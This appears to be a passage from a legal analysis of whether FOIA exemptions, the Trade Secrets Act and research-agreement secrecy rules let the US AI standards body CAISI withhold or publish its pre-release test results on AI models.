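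Courts agree more about agencies that say they will not keep information confidential. In 2020 a California judge ruled that companies had lost any claim to confidentiality because the Labor Department had said it would post their information online. In 2021 a New York judge reached a similar result for animal dealers because the agencies involved had publicly declared that they would not treat the documents as confidential. Another California judge that year considered a loan application form that mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act. The judge read those references as a warning that the government might disclose the applicant's information in some circumstances, and held that the agency had given no assurance of confidentiality.

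Trial court decisions like these do not bind other judges, but they suggest that CAISI could tell developers in advance which categories of submitted material it intends to publish. Exemption 4 would then probably not cover those categories, and a developer would also have trouble arguing under the Trade Secrets Act that the information was confidential. But developers could respond by withholding that material, so CAISI would have to decide how much access it was willing to risk for the right to publish.

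### Trade secrets and capability data

The narrow definition of a trade secret comes from the eye-implant case. In 1979 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked the FDA for data from clinical studies of artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The records included several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA refused, relying on the broad definition of a trade secret.

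The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition for Exemption 4. It reasoned that if every useful business fact were a trade secret, the exemption's separate category of commercial information would have nothing left to cover. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not name an example that belonged only in that category. The court limited trade secrets to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices used in making a product, and required a direct relationship between the information and the production process. Reports of patients' bad reactions did not qualify because their connection with how companies made the lenses was "tangential at best".

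A developer's capability data look much like those reports. If its internal tests show that a model solved half of a set of hacking challenges, that figure describes what the finished model can do, and a competitor could not use it to train a similar one. The D.C. Circuit made the same distinction in 2001 when it held that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets because they related only to the end product. A training recipe would still qualify as a trade secret, and parts of a test report might too if they explained how particular training data had produced a capability.

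A requester who defeats a trade secret claim may still not get the records, however. The lens manufacturers kept most of theirs secret as confidential commercial information. The data were commercial because the companies needed them to win approval to sell their lenses. To show that the data were also confidential, the companies had submitted evidence that competitors would benefit from disclosure. Under Argus Leader, they would no longer need that evidence. A developer with unpublished test results is therefore in a stronger position than the lens manufacturers were in 1983, even though neither could claim a trade secret.

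### What counts as commercial

Information is not commercial under Exemption 4 just because it is kept private. In Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice (CREW v. DOJ, 2023), the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", and that the commercial consequences of disclosing it are not enough. The Justice Department had withheld contractors' names, partly because disclosure might affect their business. The court held that the department had not explained in enough detail why the names qualified.

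The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) relied on that decision in a dispute over workforce reports like those in Chrysler and CNA. Journalists wanted to see how many people federal contractors had employed in each of ten job categories from 2016 to 2020, broken down by sex, race and ethnicity. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected to their release, and five companies served as test cases. One was Allied Universal, which sells hours of security guards' time. The department argued that the number of guards the company employs therefore shows how much it can sell.

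The court held that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and that the headcounts met neither test. To work out Allied Universal's sales, a competitor would also need to know its guards' schedules, wages and work locations, which were not in the reports. The department also argued that a diverse workforce makes a company more competitive, but the court found this connection too indirect as well.

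The ruling has taken effect. The Labor Department never asked for a rehearing, and its deadline to seek Supreme Court review passed, according to *Ninth Circuit Issues Mandate to Enforce Its Judgment*, by the law firm NT Lakis. The Ninth Circuit issued its final order on December 29, 2025 (Seyfarth, *Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation*, 2026). The Department of Labor (2026) confirmed in a letter to the journalists that it had released the test companies' reports on February 11 and was now releasing 16,771 more from the other objectors. Parts of the lawsuit were still pending then.

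An AI developer's prices, customer lists and launch plans are clearly commercial. Its own capability tests probably are too. The Ninth Circuit listed descriptions of goods for sale as an example of commercial information and, citing the eye-implant case, also listed records of a product's health and safety performance. A requester would have a better argument that tests on a version without safeguards aren't commercial, because the developer never intends to sell that version. The size of a developer's safety team seems even less commercial, since it resembles the headcounts the Labor Department had to release.

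It is harder to say whether internal safety procedures count as commercial information. The closest examples are disputes over corporate compliance programs. In 2018 a judge in Washington, D.C., accepted that one company's program was commercial information, but in 2021 a New York judge declined to treat Volkswagen's that way. A court could rule either way on a developer's account of how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

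### The foreseeable-harm rule

Congress added a separate harm requirement in 2016, three years before Argus Leader. Under the FOIA Improvement Act, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts have disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects.

A federal court in Northern California decided in 2019 that the interest Exemption 4 protects is confidentiality itself. Any disclosure destroys confidentiality, so on this interpretation an agency can always show harm. *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023) describes this harm as "always present and foreseeable". The judge was reluctant to revive the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court had just rejected.

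The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., took a different view the same year. It required the agency to explain how releasing the specific information would cause, for example, "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests and so discourage others from submitting similar information. The phrase "genuine harm" came from Breyer's dissent. In Seife v. FDA (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, also held that the protected interests are the company's commercial or financial ones. An agency there must show it can foresee harm to those interests.

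Seife seems the better interpretation. The California approach gives the 2016 rule no effect in Exemption 4 cases, although Congress applied the rule to the exemptions generally. Argus Leader concerned the meaning of a word Congress enacted in 1966, so it does not settle the meaning of a rule Congress added fifty years later. Requesters can also avoid the California approach by filing their FOIA suits in Washington, D.C., wherever they live.

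CAISI could probably satisfy the stricter version for a training method by describing what a competitor would gain. It would also argue that developers would stop volunteering information if it released their documents. Judges in Washington have accepted such arguments, but they expect detail. In 2022, one judge agreed that companies might become less candid with the Federal Communications Commission but found the agency's explanation of the competitive harm too vague.

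It is less clear what a court should do with a test result that is useless to competitors but would alarm the public. The pre-2019 test did not count customers lost through bad publicity. Breyer's broader idea of harm excluded mere embarrassment but included disclosures that might discourage customers from using a company's products. A developer could therefore argue that its worst biology result must stay secret because publication would cost it sales. If courts accepted this, the most worrying results would be the easiest to withhold, which is hard to reconcile with FOIA's purpose.

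The 2016 rule does not require agencies to show harm when another law prohibits disclosure. If the Trade Secrets Act covers everything within Exemption 4, as CNA held, agencies could argue that they never need to show harm to withhold business information. The Ninth Circuit did not decide this point in the workforce case.

CNA was also decided when Exemption 4 was narrower. The Department of Justice acknowledges that Argus Leader may have changed the relationship between the exemption and the Trade Secrets Act. The D.C. Circuit had raised a similar possibility in 1995, after Critical Mass, and the Ninth Circuit avoided the question in 2022. If the Act expanded along with the exemption, Argus Leader widened a criminal prohibition as well as a FOIA exemption. If it did not, officials may now withhold some private business information from a requester but could also lawfully choose to publish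 it.

### Releasing part of a document

Under Exemption 4, as under the others, an agency must release the separable parts of a record. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture released the stores' names and addresses but withheld their sales. If a submission combined a secret training method with test results the developer had already published, CAISI would have to black out the method and release the results. It would not have to release pages on which redaction left only disconnected words.

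Agencies have to justify what they withhold. In 2020 a federal judge in Massachusetts faulted the Federal Trade Commission for not explaining, document by document, why records concerning Facebook were commercial. CAISI therefore still has to review a submission even if the developer has marked every page "confidential."

### Secrecy by agreement

Critics of Argus Leader argue that it lets companies make information confidential just by claiming that it is. Varadarajan (2024) writes in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the decision has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information from journalists and watchdog groups that investigate health risks, environmental harm and failures of government oversight. Bell raises the concern in *Food Marketing Institute* that the decision could make federal spending less transparent. Breyer objected that a tool for examining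 how officials deal with companies "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so".

In 1983 the D.C. Circuit said that agencies cannot change what FOIA requires by promising confidentiality. Since Argus Leader, however, such a promise can help make information exempt. An official who expects awkward requests about a program therefore has a reason to offer companies secrecy at the start, whether or not they ask for it.

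Defenders of Argus Leader can answer that a company must do more than assert confidentiality. It must actually keep the information private, the information itself must be commercial, and in most courts the agency must show a foreseeable harm. Varadarajan also sees two recent appeals court decisions as a promising way to limit the damage. The Argus Leader majority reasoned that companies may not cooperate with federal programs unless they know how the government will treat their information. INPO, for example, could hardly have expected plant employees to be as candid if their comments were going to appear in newspapers.

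This defense is persuasive for documents such as a training description, which CAISI has no power to demand and the public has little need to read. It is weaker for a developer's own evidence that its model is dangerous. The developer may want to keep that evidence private to protect its sales, and CAISI may agree to keep its access to the next model. Exemption 4 does not require anyone to weigh those reasons against the public's interest in knowing about the danger. A journalist could prove that a biology result was important to public safety and still lose a FOIA case if the result was private and commercial and its release would harm the developer's business.

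## Whether results the government produced itself are protected

Exemption 4 covers commercial information only if the government "obtained" it "from a person". A developer's description of its training method clearly meets that condition. But nobody outside the government supplied CAISI's finding that o1 solved 45% of its hacking challenges. In cases about similar findings on hearing aids, hospital bills and defense contractors, courts have mostly held that an agency's own analysis falls outside the exemption unless releasing it would reveal information that a company supplied.

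According to the Department of Justice, a "person" can be a company, a state government or an agency of a foreign government, but not a federal agency. CAISI therefore could not bring a score under Exemption 4 by getting it from the National Security Agency. UK AISI would count as a person, and the information a person supplies does not have to concern its own business. If UK AISI gave CAISI unpublished biology findings about an American model, Exemption 4 could cover them as long as they were commercial and confidential. This could be true even if the exemption did not cover CAISI's own findings about the same model.

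### The hearing aid case

The closest case to AI testing is more than fifty years old and involved NIST under its former name, the National Bureau of Standards. In 1955 the Veterans Administration (VA) began testing hearing aids to decide which ones to buy for veterans. Manufacturers that wanted a contract sent free samples, and the bureau measured properties such as distortion and background noise. The VA then used a formula, which it called the scoring scheme, to turn these raw scores into a single quality score for each model. It gave each manufacturer the raw scores for its own models, but gave nobody the quality scores or the formula.

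In September 1967, two months after FOIA took effect, Consumers Union asked the VA for all three. The nonprofit published *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine with a circulation of about 1.5 million. The VA refused, and Consumers Union sued.

Judge Croake (1969), in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, found that none of FOIA's exemptions applied. On Exemption 4, he reasoned that the test results were "generated within the government", by public employees using public equipment. Only the hearing aids came from outside. If the VA had bought them, it would undoubtedly have had to release the results, and he did not think getting them free should change the public's rights. He also found that the VA had not promised secrecy. In its invitation to bid, the VA told manufacturers that the results were mainly for its own use, but warned that it might lose control over their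 release.

The VA also relied on Exemption 5, FOIA's exemption for internal deliberations. Croake distinguished advice from facts, reasoning that the raw scores were objective measurements, the scoring scheme was a formula rather than a recommendation, and the quality scores were the formula's output.

Even so, the judge ordered the VA to release only the raw scores for the 1968 contract year. He believed that a court could refuse to order the release of non-exempt records if the agency proved that disclosure would do significantly more harm than good. He ordered the raw scores released because they would help professionals, and most laypeople would not understand them well enough to be misled. He let the VA withhold the quality scores because buyers might assume that the top-rated model was best for them, although different kinds of hearing loss need different aids, and salespeople might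 present the scores as VA recommendations.

Croake withheld the formula because manufacturers could have used it to design hearing aids that did well on the VA's tests, which would have left the agency with less variety to choose from. CAISI has a similar reason to keep its test questions private, since developers could train their models on them.

The VA predicted that manufacturers would submit fewer models if it published the quality scores. Croake found no concrete evidence of this and pointed out that the VA could buy its own samples for a five-figure sum. CAISI could not do the same with an unreleased model, which is not for sale.

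Judge Anderson dismissed the appeal in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Veterans Administration* (1971) without ruling on any of these points. Nothing remained to decide because the VA had changed its policy and given Consumers Union everything it had asked for, including the quality scores and the formula. At the appeal hearing, the government conceded that the test results fell within no exemption and that no public interest justified withholding them.

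The case is therefore one trial judge's decision followed by a government concession. When the D.C. Circuit decided National Parks, it took its three conditions for commercial information from Croake's opinion, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1974) copy of that ruling shows. But his balancing of harms is hard to reconcile with the modern view that an agency may withhold a record only if one of the nine exemptions covers it. To keep its test questions private today, CAISI would need an exemption that covers them, and Exemption 4 would probably not cover questions that its own staff wrote.

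### Company data in a government document

The D.C. Circuit gave Croake's reading some support. In *Board of Trade v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Robinson (1980) wrote that courts limit Exemption 4 to data "which have not been generated within the Government". The dispute was about the names of people who had criticized a plywood futures contract, so the court did not need to apply that limit.

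The rule is harder to apply when a government document contains a company's information. Norris Industries, which made artillery warheads for the Army, had claimed extra money under its contract. Gulf & Western, whose former division competed with Norris, wanted the government's audit report. The government blacked out Norris's actual costs, its scrap rates (the share of its output it discarded) and a calculation of its break-even point. Gulf & Western objected that government auditors had produced this information. In *Gulf & Western Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1979), Judge Van Dusen, writing for the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government because the deleted passages either contained information that Norris had supplied or would have let a reader extrapolate it.

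Twenty years later, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to use that ruling to protect an audit of Medicare billing by doctors at the University of Pennsylvania. The audit led to a $30 million settlement, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s publisher asked for the file. HHS withheld its statistical analyses of the billing errors. It admitted that it had created most of the documents but argued that it had "obtained" them from the doctors' practice because they were based on the practice's raw data.

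In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Department of Health & Human Services* (1999), Judge Robertson replied, "That argument does not work." An audit contains the government's analysis as well as what a company supplied. The error rate at Pennsylvania came from the auditors' own examination of the bills, whereas Norris already had a scrap rate before the auditors wrote it down.

In a 2019 case about Lockheed Martin, a court reached a similar result for different reasons. Lockheed took part in a Defense Department program meant to direct more subcontracts to small businesses. Every year officials rated each contractor's performance, using terms such as "exceptional" or "marginal". The American Small Business League requested about 2,000 pages of records. According to FOIA Advisor's *First court opinion on Exemption 4 post-Argus Leader* (2019), Judge William Alsup's ruling was the first on the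 exemption after the Supreme Court changed the test.

In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the department withhold Lockheed's own plans and reports but not the government's evaluations. Under *Argus Leader*, information is "confidential" only if its owner keeps it private, and Alsup held that the evaluations did not belong to the companies. The department had to release its ratings, a finding that one report was "considered not accurate", and a finding that a company had missed a goal by a certain percentage. Alsup ordered the department to release redacted versions of twelve documents it had withheld in full, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Am. Small Bus. League v. DOD* (2019).

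The finding about the missed goal is especially useful to a requester seeking AI test results. It made public an unflattering fact about a company's performance that the company had not chosen to publish, and Alsup still treated the finding as the government's information.

### Cases that favor companies

Other courts have protected government work that relied heavily on a company's data. In a 2007 Oregon decision cited by the Department of Justice, the judge found that Bureau of Land Management research "piggyback[ed]" on a company's data so much that it was not truly independent. In 2000 the Third Circuit treated a ratio as the employers' information because the Labor Department had calculated it from figures they supplied.

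The most important recent example is Flyers Rights v. FAA. In 2021 a judge in Washington, D.C., let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments because they included an airplane manufacturer's information and could have let readers work out more of it. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023. An AI developer would cite the case to oppose publishing any passage in which CAISI's staff discuss how a model works.

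Agencies still have to show which parts of a document came from the company. In 2013 another Washington judge faulted the Federal Communications Commission for not explaining how every part of a document its own staff had written could have come from an outsider.

The case that looks most like product testing involved raisin inspections. Department of Agriculture inspectors sampled raisins from packers' processing lines and recorded their weight, color, size, sugar and moisture. One packer, Lion Raisins, suspected the inspectors of fraud and wanted to compare its own results with those of six competitors. The Ninth Circuit let the department withhold the competitors' inspection sheets under Exemption 4, even though government inspectors had written them.

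*Lion Raisins Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2004) is weak authority for withholding a test score by itself, though a developer could present it as a ruling that the government's measurements of a company's product are exempt. Judge Tashima never discussed whether the department had obtained the information from a person. The dispute was about competitive harm, which came mostly from details that showed what the competitors were packing and how much. The times of the samples, for example, revealed when a packer was working long hours. On appeal Lion said that it wanted little more than "the bare analysis of the raisins", but the court declined to consider that narrower request because Lion had raised it too late.

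### Transcripts, scores and judgements

Official judgements are the easiest part of a CAISI test file to categorise. A conclusion that a model could help a novice build a weapon is the government's own evaluation, much like Lockheed's rating, so Exemption 4 probably does not cover it. If officials wrote it as advice before a decision, they might be able to withhold it under Exemption 5 instead.

Exemption 5 might be less useful once CAISI has shared a document with the developer. Robertson held that HHS could not use the exemption to withhold audit documents it had given to the doctors' practice. He was considering legal privileges, not the protection for policy advice, but a requester could make the same argument about the initial findings CAISI sends to developers.

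Scores are probably the government's information too, because CAISI chooses the tasks, runs them and marks the results. Some passages would still need redaction. If CAISI reported that a model scored ten points lower on CAISI's test than on the developer's unpublished version of the same test, a reader who knew CAISI's score could work out the developer's score. Under Gulf & Western, CAISI could therefore withhold the comparison.

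Transcripts are the hardest to classify. Because the model wrote most of the text, often on the developer's own computers, the developer could argue that CAISI literally obtained every word from it. CAISI could answer that the model produced those words only because government testers prompted it, and that a transcript is raw test data like the bureau's measurements of hearing aids. Croake did not think it mattered who had supplied the samples, and by the same reasoning it should not matter who owns the computers. But a competitor could learn little about how to build a hearing aid from its distortion reading, and might learn how a developer trained its model from a long record of the model's reasoning. A court would probably let CAISI withhold the passages that reveal training methods and require it to release the rest, although none of these cases involved anything like a model's output.

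A developer might call a result a trade secret to avoid the "obtained from a person" condition, which the Department of Justice applies to commercial information but not to trade secrets. But a trade secret must relate to how a company makes its product. LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 ruling about Tyson Foods, which had sold beef labeled as having lower greenhouse gas emissions. The judge held that Tyson's method of counting emissions was a trade secret because it was part of producing that beef, and contrasted it with "post-production data about the product's efficacy or safety". An AI model's score on a hacking test looks much more like post-production data.

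### The dispute over scores

The best argument that a score belongs to the government is that it did not exist until the government ran the test. A model has no single hacking score, because the figure depends on which challenges the testers choose, how they write the prompts, what tools they provide and how many attempts they allow. o1's 45% score might well have been lower if CAISI had counted only its first attempt at each challenge. The developer could not have supplied that score and may have learned it only when CAISI shared it.

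A developer's best reply is that the hearing aid case involved ordinary products. Croake emphasized that anyone with the right equipment could have run the tests. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. The model's capabilities are secret facts about something the developer built, and CAISI can measure them only because the developer lent it the model in confidence. On this view, a score reveals secret information just as the audit report revealed Norris's costs. A competitor that saw the score would learn how far ahead or behind the developer was, perhaps months before the release.

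The government's argument fits the wording of Exemption 4 better. Gulf & Western protected information that a company had supplied and that a reader could recover from the report. A reader cannot recover a model's weights or training recipe from a score of 45%. The reader learns how the model performed on the government's test, and the government supplied that information. The developer's argument is also too broad. Every inspection reveals some property of the thing inspected, so the same argument would have exempted the Pennsylvania error rate.

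The developer's argument is still a good reason for CAISI to wait until a model is released before publishing its results. After release, outsiders can run their own tests and the competitive value of the score falls quickly. The exception is a version with its safeguards removed, which outsiders may never be able to test.

### The mismatch with the Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act does not require information to come from a person outside the government. Its phrase "by reason of any examination or investigation" fairly describes a CAISI test, so the Act, which is a criminal statute, could still cover a score that falls outside Exemption 4.

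A developer would still have to show that the Act's list of protected subjects covers the score. It could argue that the model is its apparatus and that a score relates to its operations. CAISI could answer that the list covers how a business works and what it earns, not how well its products perform. CNA does not settle this, because the D.C. Circuit held that the Act is "at least" as broad as Exemption 4 and left open the possibility that it is broader.

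The VA relied on the Act, so Croake considered whether it covered government test results. He ruled that it did not, because anyone with the facilities could have produced the same data. That reasoning applies to an AI model on public sale but not to one that only the developer and the government can use. In a footnote, he noted the difficulty that one statute requires disclosure unless the information is exempt and another forbids disclosure unless it is authorized, but he did not have to resolve it.

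If somebody requests the results, the two statutes can be reconciled in four steps:

1. An agency must release a requested record unless an exemption applies. FOIA's text settles this.
2. Exemption 4 does not cover the government's own analysis. Trial courts have decided this for hearing aid tests, a Medicare audit and contractor ratings, and the D.C. Circuit has stated the general rule. Applying it to AI test scores is an inference, though a fairly safe one.
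3. No other exemption applies. This depends on the record, which might be classified, for example, or covered by a special confidentiality rule if the developer and CAISI signed a CRADA. The D.C. Circuit has decided that the Trade Secrets Act does not itself count as a secrecy statute under Exemption 3.
4. A release that FOIA requires is "authorized by law", so it does not violate the Trade Secrets Act. The Supreme Court suggested this in Chrysler but did not decide it.

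The fourth step is very likely right, because otherwise an official who receives a valid request for a score would have to break either FOIA or the criminal law.

### Publishing without a request

The fourth step does not clearly help if CAISI wants to publish a score that nobody has requested. FOIA requires an agency to release a record of this kind only after someone asks for it, so without a request, the argument that FOIA authorizes disclosure is much weaker. None of the decisions discussed here answers this question, so everything that follows is inference.

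CAISI could argue that the request is a formality, since anyone can make one, and that Congress can hardly have meant to imprison an official for publishing a record the agency would have had to release once someone asked. A developer would reply that a criminal statute requires actual authority, and that expecting to have it soon is not enough. The developer could add that a request gives the agency a reason to review the record and decide what to redact before releasing it.

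CAISI could also argue from Alsup's reasoning that an evaluation is the government's own information, not the company's confidential information. Under Wallington, the Trade Secrets Act would then not cover it, and CAISI would need no authorization to disclose it. This argument is attractive for official judgements, but it applies an interpretation of one word in FOIA to a different statute. A court might decide that a fact about an unreleased model is confidential under the Act if the developer and the government have both kept it secret, no matter who first wrote it down.

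NIST's statutory power to publish technical data is probably a better basis for publishing scores, despite doubts about its scope, because it does not depend on a request. CAISI would be safest publishing scores for a model already on sale, because Croake's reasoning would then also support publication.

For an unreleased model, CAISI would be in a stronger position to release test results in response to a FOIA request than to publish them on its own initiative. Once it has released a record to one requester, FOIA also requires it to post the record online if it expects others to request it. A journalist's request for a test report could therefore give CAISI clearer authority to put the report on a public website.

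## Confidentiality terms in voluntary access agreements

Before handing over a model, a developer that fears a bad score has good reason to settle what CAISI may publish, and the access agreement is the natural place to do that. Neither the government nor the five developers have published any of these agreements, so outsiders have to rely on announcements, remarks to reporters and the general law on government promises.

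### What the government has disclosed

NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. They gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing the risks. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two memoranda of understanding as "non-legally binding". Many memoranda of this kind are non-binding, but only the text of these two could confirm their status.

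By May 2026 the government and both companies had renegotiated the terms. NIST said the changes reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives to CAISI and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy. A spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither statement identified a clause that had changed.

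The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST called them "agreements" and did not specify whether they were also memoranda of understanding. It said that they allow testing in classified environments, support information-sharing and allow for a quick response to advances in AI. A result produced in a classified setting may have to stay secret even if the developer is willing to have it published.

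The announcement did not mention confidentiality. The public therefore doesn't know what the agreements count as confidential, how long any duty of secrecy lasts, who owns the transcripts and scores, or what CAISI must return or delete after a test. It also doesn't know whether a developer may read CAISI's report before publication and, if so, whether it may block the report or only comment on it. The institutes shared early findings with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, but that doesn't show that either company could block publication.

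Even the announcement soon became hard to find. On May 11, Rozen, a Reuters reporter, found that its web address led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page." The address later redirected visitors to CAISI's website. Months later, NIST's list of CAISI news still did not include the May agreements, although it included a March agreement with a nonprofit and an April evaluation of a Chinese model. The announcement's wording survives in a NIST email bulletin. Taking down a web page does not end an agreement, and the government has not announced that any of these agreements ended.

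### The White House framework

The White House's voluntary testing framework, finished in August 2026, is also secret. Officials had no plans to publish the text, and only a select group of companies would know the details, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request that month and sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

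The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its October 30 reply, the government listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the grounds for each. For the seven-page framework, the government cited national security (Exemption 1), another secrecy statute (Exemption 3), and the protection for internal deliberations and presidential communications (Exemption 5).

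The government used Exemption 4 only for 28 emails and letters that told AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. It said it had drawn up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. It did not claim that the framework itself was a business secret.

This fits the case law on who supplied the information. Officials wrote the framework, while companies supplied their customers' names. If a journalist requested CAISI's access agreements, the government would probably have trouble withholding standard terms under Exemption 4. It would have a better case for withholding an attachment that named an unreleased model or gave its launch date.

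### What a promise can do

If an access agreement's only sentence on secrecy is a promise by CAISI to keep everything it learns from testing confidential, the effect of that promise depends on the record.

The agreement's promise of confidentiality helps CAISI refuse a FOIA request for a developer's description of its training method, because it supplies the assurance of privacy that some courts require under Argus Leader. The promise doesn't need to be an enforceable contract for this purpose.

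A promise of confidentiality gives much less protection to a score that CAISI produced than to information a developer supplied, because the government's own finding is not "obtained from a person". If a journalist requested the score and no other exemption applied, CAISI would have to release it despite the promise.

A promise of confidentiality has the most effect when nobody has requested the score, because a director who might otherwise have posted it would have to break the agency's promise to do so. The same clause could therefore keep a score off CAISI's website for years but fail to prevent its release the first time a journalist requested it.

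A developer could try to avoid disclosure under FOIA with a clause on ownership. FOIA covers only "agency records", and the Supreme Court held in Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts (1989) that a record qualifies only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The D.C. Circuit decides who controls a document by considering whether its creator meant to keep control, whether the agency may use and dispose of it freely, how much agency staff relied on it, and whether it has become part of the agency's files.

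Under this test, how CAISI handles a document probably matters more than who owns it under the agreement. If CAISI's scientists read a training description on the developer's computers and never take a copy, CAISI may have no record to release. If they store thousands of transcripts on CAISI's own system and base a report on them, a clause giving the developer ownership would probably not keep the transcripts outside FOIA. A clause requiring CAISI to delete the transcripts might keep them out, but federal records law limits what an agency may destroy.

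Clauses that let a developer review a report before publication also vary in strength. The weakest gives the developer a copy a few days early. A stronger one lets the developer correct errors and point out passages that would reveal its secrets, which also helps CAISI, because the developer knows best which details a competitor could use. The strongest requires the developer's consent to publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a consent rule for INPO's safety reports, but INPO had written those reports itself. A similar rule for CAISI's findings would let a company block publication of the government's own conclusions about its product.

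### Research agreements with a secrecy rule of their own

Congress has created one type of agreement that can protect government test results from FOIA, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A CRADA lets a federal laboratory do joint research with an outside partner such as a company or university. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and services but may not pay the partner. The secrecy rules in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7) treat the partner's information differently from the research results.

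Subparagraph (A) indefinitely prohibits disclosure of "trade secrets or commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential", in the sense of Exemption 4, that the laboratory obtained from the partner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the provision, so an agency can use Exemption 3 as well as Exemption 4 to refuse a request for this information. Under Exemption 3, the agency would not have to show foreseeable harm, because another law prohibits disclosure, but it would still have to show that the information is commercial and confidential.

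Subparagraph (B) covers information that results from the joint work, including what government staff produce. The laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections against the dissemination of such information", including exemption from FOIA, for "up to 5 years after development". The information must be something that would be a trade secret or confidential business information if the partner had supplied it.

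That condition removes the main weakness in a developer's claim that a score should be kept secret. Under Exemption 4, it matters that CAISI produced the score itself, but under subparagraph (B), the director treats the score as if the developer had supplied it, then considers whether it would be commercial and confidential. A developer's own unpublished hacking score probably would be, so CAISI's score probably qualifies too. Even an official judgement that the model is dangerous might qualify, since a company's private assessment of its product's dangers can also be commercial information.

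Suppose CAISI and a developer sign a CRADA in January 2027, and the director decides to protect the results for the full five years the statute allows. On March 1, 2027, CAISI finishes a test in which an unreleased model solves 60 of 100 hacking challenges. The developer releases the model in June, and a journalist requests the score in September. CAISI may refuse that request and any later one until March 1, 2032.

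The five years run from the date CAISI developed the result, so the result of a second test that ended on November 1, 2027 would be protected until November 1, 2032. When a period ends, CAISI needs another exemption to keep withholding that result. The training description that the developer handed over in January 2027 stays protected for as long as it remains confidential. If the parties had signed an ordinary memorandum, CAISI would probably have had to release the score in 2027.

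If the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had taken place under CRADAs with the full five years of protection, CAISI could have kept the results secret until late 2029, when they would be mainly of historical interest.

But the director doesn't have to use the full five years, because the statute only sets a maximum. The director could protect a score only until the model's release, or protect the transcripts and publish the score at once. If the developer published the score itself, the score would no longer be confidential and its protection would end. A CRADA could also commit CAISI to publish on a fixed date. A developer with a strong bargaining position would presumably ask for five years.

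Courts have seldom had to apply these rules. The U.S. Department of Justice lists two decisions, from 1996 and 2002, that accepted the provision as a ground for withholding. The earlier one, DeLorme Publishing v. NOAA, was about digital nautical charts that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had developed with a private partner. Neither case involved the government's safety findings about a partner's product.

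### Whether CAISI's agreements are CRADAs

CAISI has announced one CRADA of its own, with a partner that does not develop frontier models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the March 2026 agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data held by different organizations. The partners are studying how to test an AI system when the model, the data or the test questions must remain confidential.

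Promises of secrecy might matter less if CAISI's test could run inside the developer's own system and send back only the score. CAISI would then hold few of the developer's secrets and could not leak or release the rest. It would still hold the score, so the dispute about publishing it would remain.

Several model developers have probably signed a different CRADA, which NIST requires of organizations that join its Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group that works on measurement and standards. The members the government named in 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Members may contribute models to the consortium's work, so a developer could argue that a particular test was part of that work. But the access agreements are separate documents, and the government has never described pre-release testing as a consortium project.

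Officials have not publicly identified any of the five access agreements as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). They have consistently called the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements memoranda of understanding, even after the renegotiation. The legal form of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements is not public. NIST used the term CRADA in the title of the OpenMined announcement, which suggests that it uses the term when an agreement is a CRADA.

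However, an agreement's title does not determine whether it is a CRADA. According to NIST's news list, CAISI also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration. That memorandum cannot be a CRADA because both parties are federal agencies. The statute defines a CRADA as "any agreement" under which a laboratory and an outside party each contribute resources towards "specified research or development efforts". A developer could argue that its own memorandum meets this definition because CAISI contributes testers, the developer contributes a model, and NIST described the 2024 agreements as a research collaboration.

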